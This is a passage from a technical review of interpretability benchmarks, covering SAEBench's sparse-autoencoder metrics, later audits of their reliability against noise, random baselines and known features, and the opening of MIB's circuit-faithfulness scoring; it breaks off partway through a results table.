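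Running all eight metrics takes just under two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card, plus some set-up time. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing SAEs with one another.

### Reconstruction, descriptions and probes

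Loss recovered is the traditional metric. Researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A high score should mean that the SAE keeps the information the model needs. Suppose the three losses are 2.4, 2.6 and 12.4. The reconstructions raise the loss by 0.2, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 18% on (geometric) average. The score is still 9.8 / 10 = 0.98, because zeros raise the loss by 10.

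For automated interpretation, GPT-4o-mini reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of these do, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. A high score should mean that people can understand individual latents, but if none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 71%.

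Sparse probing measures whether one latent, or a few, can represent a concept that people have named. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For the task of recognising French text, researchers average each latent's values over the tokens of a text and choose the latent whose average differs most between French and other texts. If one latent averages 3.0 on French and 0.1 on other texts, while another averages 5.0 and 4.8, they choose the first. They then fit a logistic regression to that latent's value alone using 4,000 texts and test it on 1,000 more. If it classifies 960 correctly, the score is 0.96.

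If the SAE had split French into one latent for legal French and another for everyday French, either alone would miss many French texts and the score would fall. Versions of the metric that use two or five latents penalize such splits less. All the SAEs clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a probe on single entries of the activation, but their scores were so close that the metric did little to distinguish between designs. The one-latent version also tests at most 35 of the dictionary's 65,000 latents, one for each task.

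SAEBench gained a second version, called sae-probes, after publication. It uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study instead of the original five. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it also uses cross-validation to set how strongly the probe penalises large weights.

### Feature absorption

A latent can seem to track a concept and still miss some cases for no apparent reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in a GemmaScope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not to "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in all its spellings, is active on that word instead.

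The specific latent, 1085, had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature. Its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. It is only about a fifth as similar to that direction as latent 6510 is, but it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching latent 1085 off strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had hardly any effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

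The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE with a clean latent for each feature needs two active latents to represent the word. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE needs only one active latent and reconstructs the input just as well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate in exactly those cases. They proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They worry most about uses where a latent must activate in every relevant case, such as detecting deception.

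SAEBench measures absorption with first letters, because the correct answer is never in doubt. A linear probe on the activations supplies a direction $p$ for each letter, and sparse probing finds the letter's main latents. For each word whose letter the probe gets right, but where the main latents supply less than the full signal along $p$, the score is

$$\text{Absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

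where $a_i$ is how active latent $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction, and "other" covers the remaining latents that point the same way as $p$. On "short", the main latent contributes nothing, so the score is 1. On a word where the main latent contributes 3 and others contribute 1, it is 0.25. Words whose main latents supply the full signal score 0. The final figure is the average over words, and SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this average so that higher is better.

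The original absorption metric counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent took over. It also relied on switching latents off, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. The new version works at every layer and also counts partial absorption. Both versions test only spelling, so a good score is indirect evidence about concepts such as deception.

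### Changing and removing concepts

The other four metrics involve interventions on latents. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity and leave the rest alone. For example, the model reads a prompt about Paris, and researchers replace part of the activation at "Paris" with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part holds only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is how often the intended fact changes, the Isolation score is how often other facts stay the same, and the RAVEL score is the average of the two.

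On Llama-2-7B, with entities the methods had not seen in training, swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, an SAE scored 48.6%, and a form of DAS trained for both goals scored 60.1%. A perfect score may be impossible, because a model doesn't have to store all facts separately. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, yet SAEBench uses that pair to explain the metric.

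SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers cities and Nobel laureates and uses 7,000 labelled examples to learn which latents to swap. A high score should mean that separate latents hold separate facts. The supervised reference method scored 0.87, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports 0.71 for a GemmaScope SAE.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the experiment in which Marks and his colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier by hand. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, start with biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear classifier trained on this set picks up both signals. They then train a separate probe for gender, with weights $P$, and rank the latents by

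$$I = (d \cdot P)(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction and the bracket is the difference in its average activity between the two genders. They set the highest-ranked latents to zero, 20 of them in SAEBench's main results, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set that includes male nurses and female professors:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

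Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% of the balanced set right ($A_{\text{base}}$), and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95% ($A_{\text{oracle}}$). If zeroing the latents raises the biased classifier to 74% ($A_{\text{abl}}$), the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.4. A high score should mean that a few latents hold most of the gender information and little else. An SAE with a merged latent for "female nurse" would do worse, because zeroing that latent also removes information about the profession. An earlier version had a language model check the chosen latents first, but scores with and without this check correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench leaves the check out.

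Biased sets need two labels per text. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one, so it works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. Researchers train a probe for each of, say, five professions, find the latents that matter most to each probe, and zero one group at a time. If $D_{ij}$ is the accuracy that the probe for class $j$ loses when they zero the latents for class $i$,

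$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean}_{i=j}\, D_{ij} - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

If zeroing a profession's latents typically lowers the accuracy of that profession's probe by 20 percentage points and that of each other probe by 2, the score is 0.18. A high score should mean that related concepts have separate latents.

The unlearning metric measures how well an SAE can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers find latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They try 16 settings and discard any that make the model fail more than 1% of the unrelated questions it could answer before. The score depends on how much the best remaining setting reduces accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. The metric is limited because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one existing test set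 for unlearning. GemmaScope SAEs for layer 19 of that model scored near zero at every size.

### What the first results showed

Good reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably predict good results on the other metrics. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Yet over most of the usual L0 range, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. P-annealing recovered less loss than Gated SAEs but had less absorption. The old ReLU design came last on reconstruction but had the best sparse-probing scores with one latent, though only at L0 above 200.

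Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the method to prevent absorption. Their main SAEs have 65,536 latents, and the loss adds up the errors of five reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2, \qquad M = \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents, and the formula omits a minor auxiliary term. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. In an ordinary SAE, the S latent can stay inactive on "short" without raising the reconstruction error, because the "short" latent can supply the missing information. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest reconstruction doesn't include the "short" latent, so its error rises if the S latent is inactive.

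Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench to compare the design with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Reconstruction worsened only slightly compared with how much absorption fell, though training took about 50% longer. The design was meant to fix faults like first-letter absorption, so its gains on other metrics matter more to the claim that it learns better features in general. Two of those metrics, SCR and TPP, later proved unreliable at their standard settings. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda are authors of both papers.

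Matryoshka's advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretation for every design, but absorption and SCR got worse for most. Matryoshka's absorption hardly changed, and its SCR score generally rose. ReLU SAEs also gained on SCR, but they started from the lowest scores. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the cause is that larger dictionaries split features more. They considered a simpler explanation, that removing 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the pattern persisted when they varied the number removed from 5 to 500.

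The best L0 also depended on the metric. Latents were often more readable at low values, while TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly better above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise anyone with a new SAE design to compare it with others at several L0 values.

The results also depended on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model represents professions and gender too weakly for a fair test. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for Matryoshka's advantage on SCR comes largely from one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

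### How later papers use the suite

Others have since adopted Matryoshka training. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, the collection of SAEs for Google's newer Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss. Researchers have also used SAEBench to argue for other SAE designs.

*OrtSAE* (2025) adds a penalty for latents that point in similar directions. At an L0 of 70, it reports 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than traditional SAEs. On SAEBench's practical tasks, its SCR score was 6% higher than theirs and its other scores were about the same. The drop in absorption is the stronger result, because researchers usually measure composition by how similar the latents' directions are, which the penalty was almost certain to reduce.

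Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, started with one of SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs. They repeatedly retrained it, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, until 197 remained as a fixed core for new SAEs. They report gains on "several SAEBench metrics". But their main version exempts the core from the sparsity limit, so up to 197 extra latents can be active on a token. The version in their appendix that also limits the core is the fairer test, since many SAEBench scores vary with L0.

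Because SAEBench has no overall score, authors also choose which metrics to report. *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves out automated interpretation because others have questioned its reliability. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, reports absorption, splitting and composition, the problems that hierarchical designs are meant to fix. Each choice is defensible, but two papers can both claim progress on SAEBench with no metrics in common.

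The released SAEs make some comparisons stricter, because researchers proposing a new design no longer have to train their own versions of rival designs, which they might tune less carefully. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares its SAEs, trained on 28.7 million tokens, with SAEBench's TopK SAEs at the same sparsity levels, using TopK checkpoints from about 30 million tokens and from the end of training. This lets readers separate the effect of the design from that of the training budget. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports scores on RAVEL and the 113-task version of sparse probing over five training runs, which shows how much the scores vary by chance.

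## Can the scores tell a good SAE from a bad or random one?

Researchers who propose a new SAE design often rely on small differences in SAEBench scores. In May 2026 David Chanin, one of the benchmark's authors, examined whether such differences are meaningful in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covers automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and both versions of sparse probing (the original and sae-probes). It leaves out absorption, which detects one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

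### Running the benchmark again

Most of these metrics involve some randomness, for example in which latents get described. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same GemmaScope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed, so all variation between the runs is noise.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he worked out how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation (at the usual 5% level):

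$$\Delta^* = 2.78 \cdot \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
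| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Suppose an existing SAE scores 0.174 on SCR with ten latents removed, and a new design scores 0.194. The new score is 11% higher, but the two SAEs may well be equally good, because the difference of 0.02 is too small to be reliable. For this metric $s$ is 0.008, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031. Averaging three runs of each SAE would lower that threshold to about 0.018, which a difference of 0.02 would just exceed. For TPP with ten latents, the threshold is about 0.039, which is larger than the score (0.025).

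RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 between runs, but their average, the RAVEL score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Changes in the two scores must almost offset each other, so a paper that reports only one of them is using a much noisier measure than the RAVEL score.

These thresholds come from one SAE, and $s$ varied by up to a factor of about two across the four SAEs that Chanin tried. They also leave out training noise, which makes two training runs of the same design produce different SAEs.

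### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at L0 values of 50 and 100) and scored them repeatedly during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores rose as the SAEs learned, as one would expect. But SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed. With ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

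Chanin treats the falling scores as a clear fault in the metrics. That follows only if more training makes an SAE better, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Training improves reconstruction, but better reconstruction can come with worse features, as it did in Matching Pursuit SAEs. The falling scores give reason to suspect the metrics, but confirming a fault requires a test against known features.

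A second experiment was closer to everyday research. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested groups drawn at each training step, each from three random seeds. He split the variation in each score by how much came from this setting, from the seed and from when the score was measured. If a score were pure noise, there would be less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the setting accounted for more than a fifth of its variation.

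Only 7 of 34 metrics passed this bar, counting each number of latents as a separate metric. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents.

For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, each seed produced a different winner. This is weak evidence against these metrics by itself, because randomly chosen winners would all differ 38% of the time, or for about 13 of 34 metrics.

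Even metrics that separate the SAEs can rank them differently. Reconstruction error was best with one nested group for every seed, while the sae-probes score with five latents was best with two groups. The average rank correlation between all sufficiently informative metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. SAEBench can therefore tell apart designs that differ a lot, but it is little help in comparing the small adjustments that researchers usually study.

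### SAEs of known quality

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, where he could compute how well each one had recovered the true features. He then built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks. A probing task might involve detecting whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether at least one of two features is. He also added a perfect SAE, whose 4,096 latents are the first 4,096 true features.

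With ten latents removed, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so removing ten also removes others that the classifier may need. SCR's rank correlation with GT-MCC, which measures how well latent directions match true features, fell from +0.65 with ten latents removed to −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower when 500 were removed.

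TPP with ten latents had a correlation of about zero. Strangely, the correlation was higher (+0.42) on features that the SAEs were too small to have latents for. Chanin advises against using either metric, which weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

Sparse probing's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. Its correlations with GT-F1, which measures whether latents activate at the right times, were lower and in one case negative. Chanin counts a metric as valid if it correlates with either measure, which is lenient. The probing tasks can also be too easy. With 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their GT-MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

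Across all the tests, sae-probes did best overall. Chanin credits its many datasets and more careful fitting of the probes, and suggests using both in other metrics. Scoring the same 1,000 latents in every run would also help, since it halved the noise in automated interpretation. But an experiment with two deliberately damaged SAEs shows that sae-probes can miss some kinds of damage. For the first, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a GemmaScope SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction. For the second, he used random weights throughout and tuned the threshold to keep the same L0.

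| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Chanin used smaller versions of some tests here, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Shuffling the decoder did not change the first three metrics, because they depend only on when latents activate. Steering with an SAE uses the decoder's directions, and a good sae-probes score doesn't show that these are right. SCR and TPP do at least detect a fault as gross as a shuffled decoder. The random SAE scored lower than the original on every metric, but its 0.745 on sae-probes could easily be mistaken for the score of a weak SAE that had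 learned something.

The audit ran its training experiments only on Gemma-2-2B and did not test RAVEL or automated interpretation against known features. The results on artificial data also depend on how the data is generated. When Chanin changed how often features appear or how much their strengths vary, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation came from only five trained SAEs.

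### SAEs with frozen random parts

Three months before the audit, Korznikov and colleagues had also tested whether high scores mean that an SAE has found real features. In their synthetic test, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features.

In an easier version, where all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that they could be recovered. BatchTopK recovered three features. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its rule that the same number of latents must be active on every input.

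That advantage may not carry over to language models, where the gap between partly random and trained SAEs was about the same for TopK as for other designs. The ranking of designs isn't settled on artificial data either. Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, but it came first in the benchmark's original study, which used different training settings and scores.

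For real activations, the researchers trained SAEs in which some part stays random. They made three versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps the random direction it started with. Training still sets the encoder, which has about 170 million weights for Gemma-2-2B, so the SAE learns when to activate each latent.
- **Frozen encoder.** Every latent responds to a random direction in the activation. Training sets the threshold above which it becomes active, and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
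- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The encoder learns freely, and the decoder's directions may move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

Despite its name, the soft-frozen version lets every latent partly align with a feature. A latent whose starting direction $w$ is at right angles to some feature $f$ can move to $0.8w + 0.6f$, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is practically zero, but their calculation covers only complete alignment.

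In the paper's headline comparison, partly random SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL. The full results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B show that the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different versions of the partly random SAEs.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
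|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No version matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The frozen decoder scores close to it on probing but far below it on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite.

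Much of this follows from what each version still learns. Automated interpretation depends only on when latents activate, and both decoder-frozen versions learn that normally, so their high scores are unsurprising. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Probing with one latent picks the best of 73,728 for each concept, so some will fit by chance. RAVEL uses labels to learn which latents to swap, which helps a poor dictionary somewhat.

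The editing scores of trained and frozen SAEs are even closer at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, but mostly because editing hardly worked with any of the SAEs. Trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and 0.53 there, and frozen ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that left every answer unchanged would get 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, and so a RAVEL score of 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests with three seeds per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the paper's statement that the frozen versions "match" it is too strong as a general description. The gaps are still too small for these scores to count as proof that latents point along the model's features. Tightening the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, even though the 0.95 limit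 caps the similarity to a perpendicular feature at about 0.31.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the direction of a single latent matters, even if SAEs represent features by groups of latents, because people label and steer with single latents. They add that even with five latents, the best frozen version was only 3–8% behind in probing. They describe their work as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin's fully random SAE did worse on every metric, which supports that reading. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each metric.

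### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers can also randomize the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random values, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test saliency maps. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and in others they randomized these too.

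For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, the AUROC for random models was close to that for trained ones, especially in the largest model. In a control, the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the AUROC fell almost to chance.

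The control suggests that this result arises because the word "lion" still enters a random network as the same vector each time, and the random layers preserve some of that regularity. A latent that is active only on "lion" is easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about lions.

To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

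$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has log 8. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Entropy can't serve as a quality score by itself, because the meaningless control had a high value throughout.

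Heap and colleagues claim only that an average interpretability score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models. Other scores can. In the chess experiment of Karvonen and colleagues, for example, coverage was far higher for the trained model than for the random one. Coverage depends on properties the network must compute from the moves, whereas a description of a latent can be accurate even if the latent is trivial.

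### Same data, different latents

If an SAE finds a model's features, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one by similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

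Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two larger ones on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, although shared latents had better descriptions on average. One unmatched latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in another SAE activated on something unrelated.

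Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less with each other than smaller ones do. This counts against the explanation that a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, so that two SAEs could each find a different, correct selection. If that were the reason, larger SAEs should overlap more, since each would cover more of the features. Longer training did increase the overlap, so part of the difference between SAEs may come from stopping early. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not the definitive list of features that a model uses.

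SAEBench has no metric for stability across seeds, and adding one might change which designs look good. The old ReLU SAEs, which came last on reconstruction, agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK ones. Public SAEs can also hide the problem when they share a seed, as all GemmaScope SAEs do, according to the DeepMind team that made them.

### Testing against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions with a standard analysis. The analysis made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and proposes a statistical remedy. Researchers should apply their method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized ones, then compute

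$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If a trained network scores 0.84 and 3 of 20 random networks do at least as well, $p$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the score is no evidence that the method found anything the network learned. If none of the 20 does, $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes for BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers may still hold the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings. The test measures what training added to the network, which is often what people want to know when they say a model represents something.

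The paper says that such tests need not take much compute. This is true for probes, but SAEs are harder because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one chip per SAE, so 20 of them would take about 240 hours for every design and setting. Smaller SAEs would take less time but might not be comparable. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which includes using SAEs to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test in another way.

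Even when a result beats random networks, several different explanations may fit it equally well, which the paper treats as the deeper problem. For example, suppose a tiny network has two internal units, A and B, that both copy the input, and its output is 1 if either of them is 1. Someone who switches off B finds that the output is still right and concludes that A produces it. Someone who switches off A reaches the same conclusion about B. More data of the same kind can't settle the matter, so a different intervention is needed, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0. This makes the output 1, which the explanation based on B alone doesn't predict. In a network of realistic size, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

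## How are claims about circuits and causal variables scored?

When several explanations of a network fit the same observations, researchers need an intervention to tell them apart. *MIB*, which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, bases nearly all of its scores on interventions. It has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. The circuit track evaluates methods for finding the components and connections a model uses to perform a task. The causal-variable track evaluates methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition.

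### Tasks, models and paired inputs

Both tracks use the same four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them in detail: indirect object identification (IOI) and the addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits. The other two, which were much less explored, are multiple-choice questions (MCQA) whose answers are in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The causal-variable track also uses facts about cities from RAVEL.

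The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues focus on pairs of models and tasks where the model is at least 75% accurate, because explaining how a model does a task requires that the model can do it. The circuit track also includes one InterpBench network, whose true circuit is known.

Every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement activations for patching. For an IOI sentence in which John gives something to Mary, the counterfactual might make Mary the giver, which changes the correct answer to "John". The same circuit can score well or badly depending on which activations replace those outside it, so fixing the counterfactuals removes one way for researchers to get a flattering result.

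Entrants can test their methods on a public test set as often as they like, but they have to upload their results to the leaderboard for the private one. The private IOI set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. The test sets for IOI and arithmetic have 1,000 items each, but those for MCQA have only 50, so small differences in MCQA scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

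### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right answer over the counterfactual one, measured as the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities). Researchers compute $m$ for the full network $N$, for the circuit $C$ with everything outside it patched, and for the empty circuit $\emptyset$, where they patch everything. Faithfulness is

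$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

An $f$ of 0 means that the circuit does no better than no circuit, and an $f$ of 1 means that it favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Values above 1 are possible because models contain components that reduce how strongly the model favors the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does.

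Each value of $f$ scores one circuit. To score a method, *MIB* evaluates the method's circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, and plots $f$ against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best.

Suppose $m(N) = 5$ and $m(\emptyset) = -5$, so that $f = (m(C) + 5)/10$. A method produces three circuits, and each stands for a third of the range of sizes:

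| Circuit | $m(C)$ | $f$ | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Large | 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The CPR is (0.5 + 1.4 + 1.1) / 3 = 1.0, and the CMD is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. None of the three circuits behaves like the model, even though their CPR equals that of a perfect match. The small circuit is too weak and the other two are too strong, and these errors cancel in CPR but add up in CMD.

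CPR is useful for finding the parts that help a model do a task well. CMD is closer to what most people mean by an explanation, since it also counts the parts that hurt the model's performance. *MIB*'s software builds a different circuit for each score. Most methods give each connection a positive or negative number for its effect on the task. For CPR, the software keeps the connections with the highest numbers, while for CMD it keeps those with the largest effects in either direction.

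Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Seven of the nine sizes are at or below 10% of the connections, but they cover only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits were worthless up to 10% and perfect from there on would have a CMD of about 0.1, which is still respectable given that circuits chosen at random score about 0.7. But a person learns very little from a circuit with half of a network's connections, even if it is perfectly faithful.

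### Which circuit methods did best

The most direct way to score a connection is to patch it and measure how $m$ changes, but this takes a separate run for every connection. EAP estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each connection's activation by the gradient of $m$ there. The estimate can fail badly where $m$ levels off, because the gradient is close to zero even though a large change in the activation would affect $m$. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the original and counterfactual inputs or activations.

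The table averages the published scores over 11 combinations of model and task. The last column is the AUROC for finding the known connections in the InterpBench network.

| Method | CMD | CPR | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
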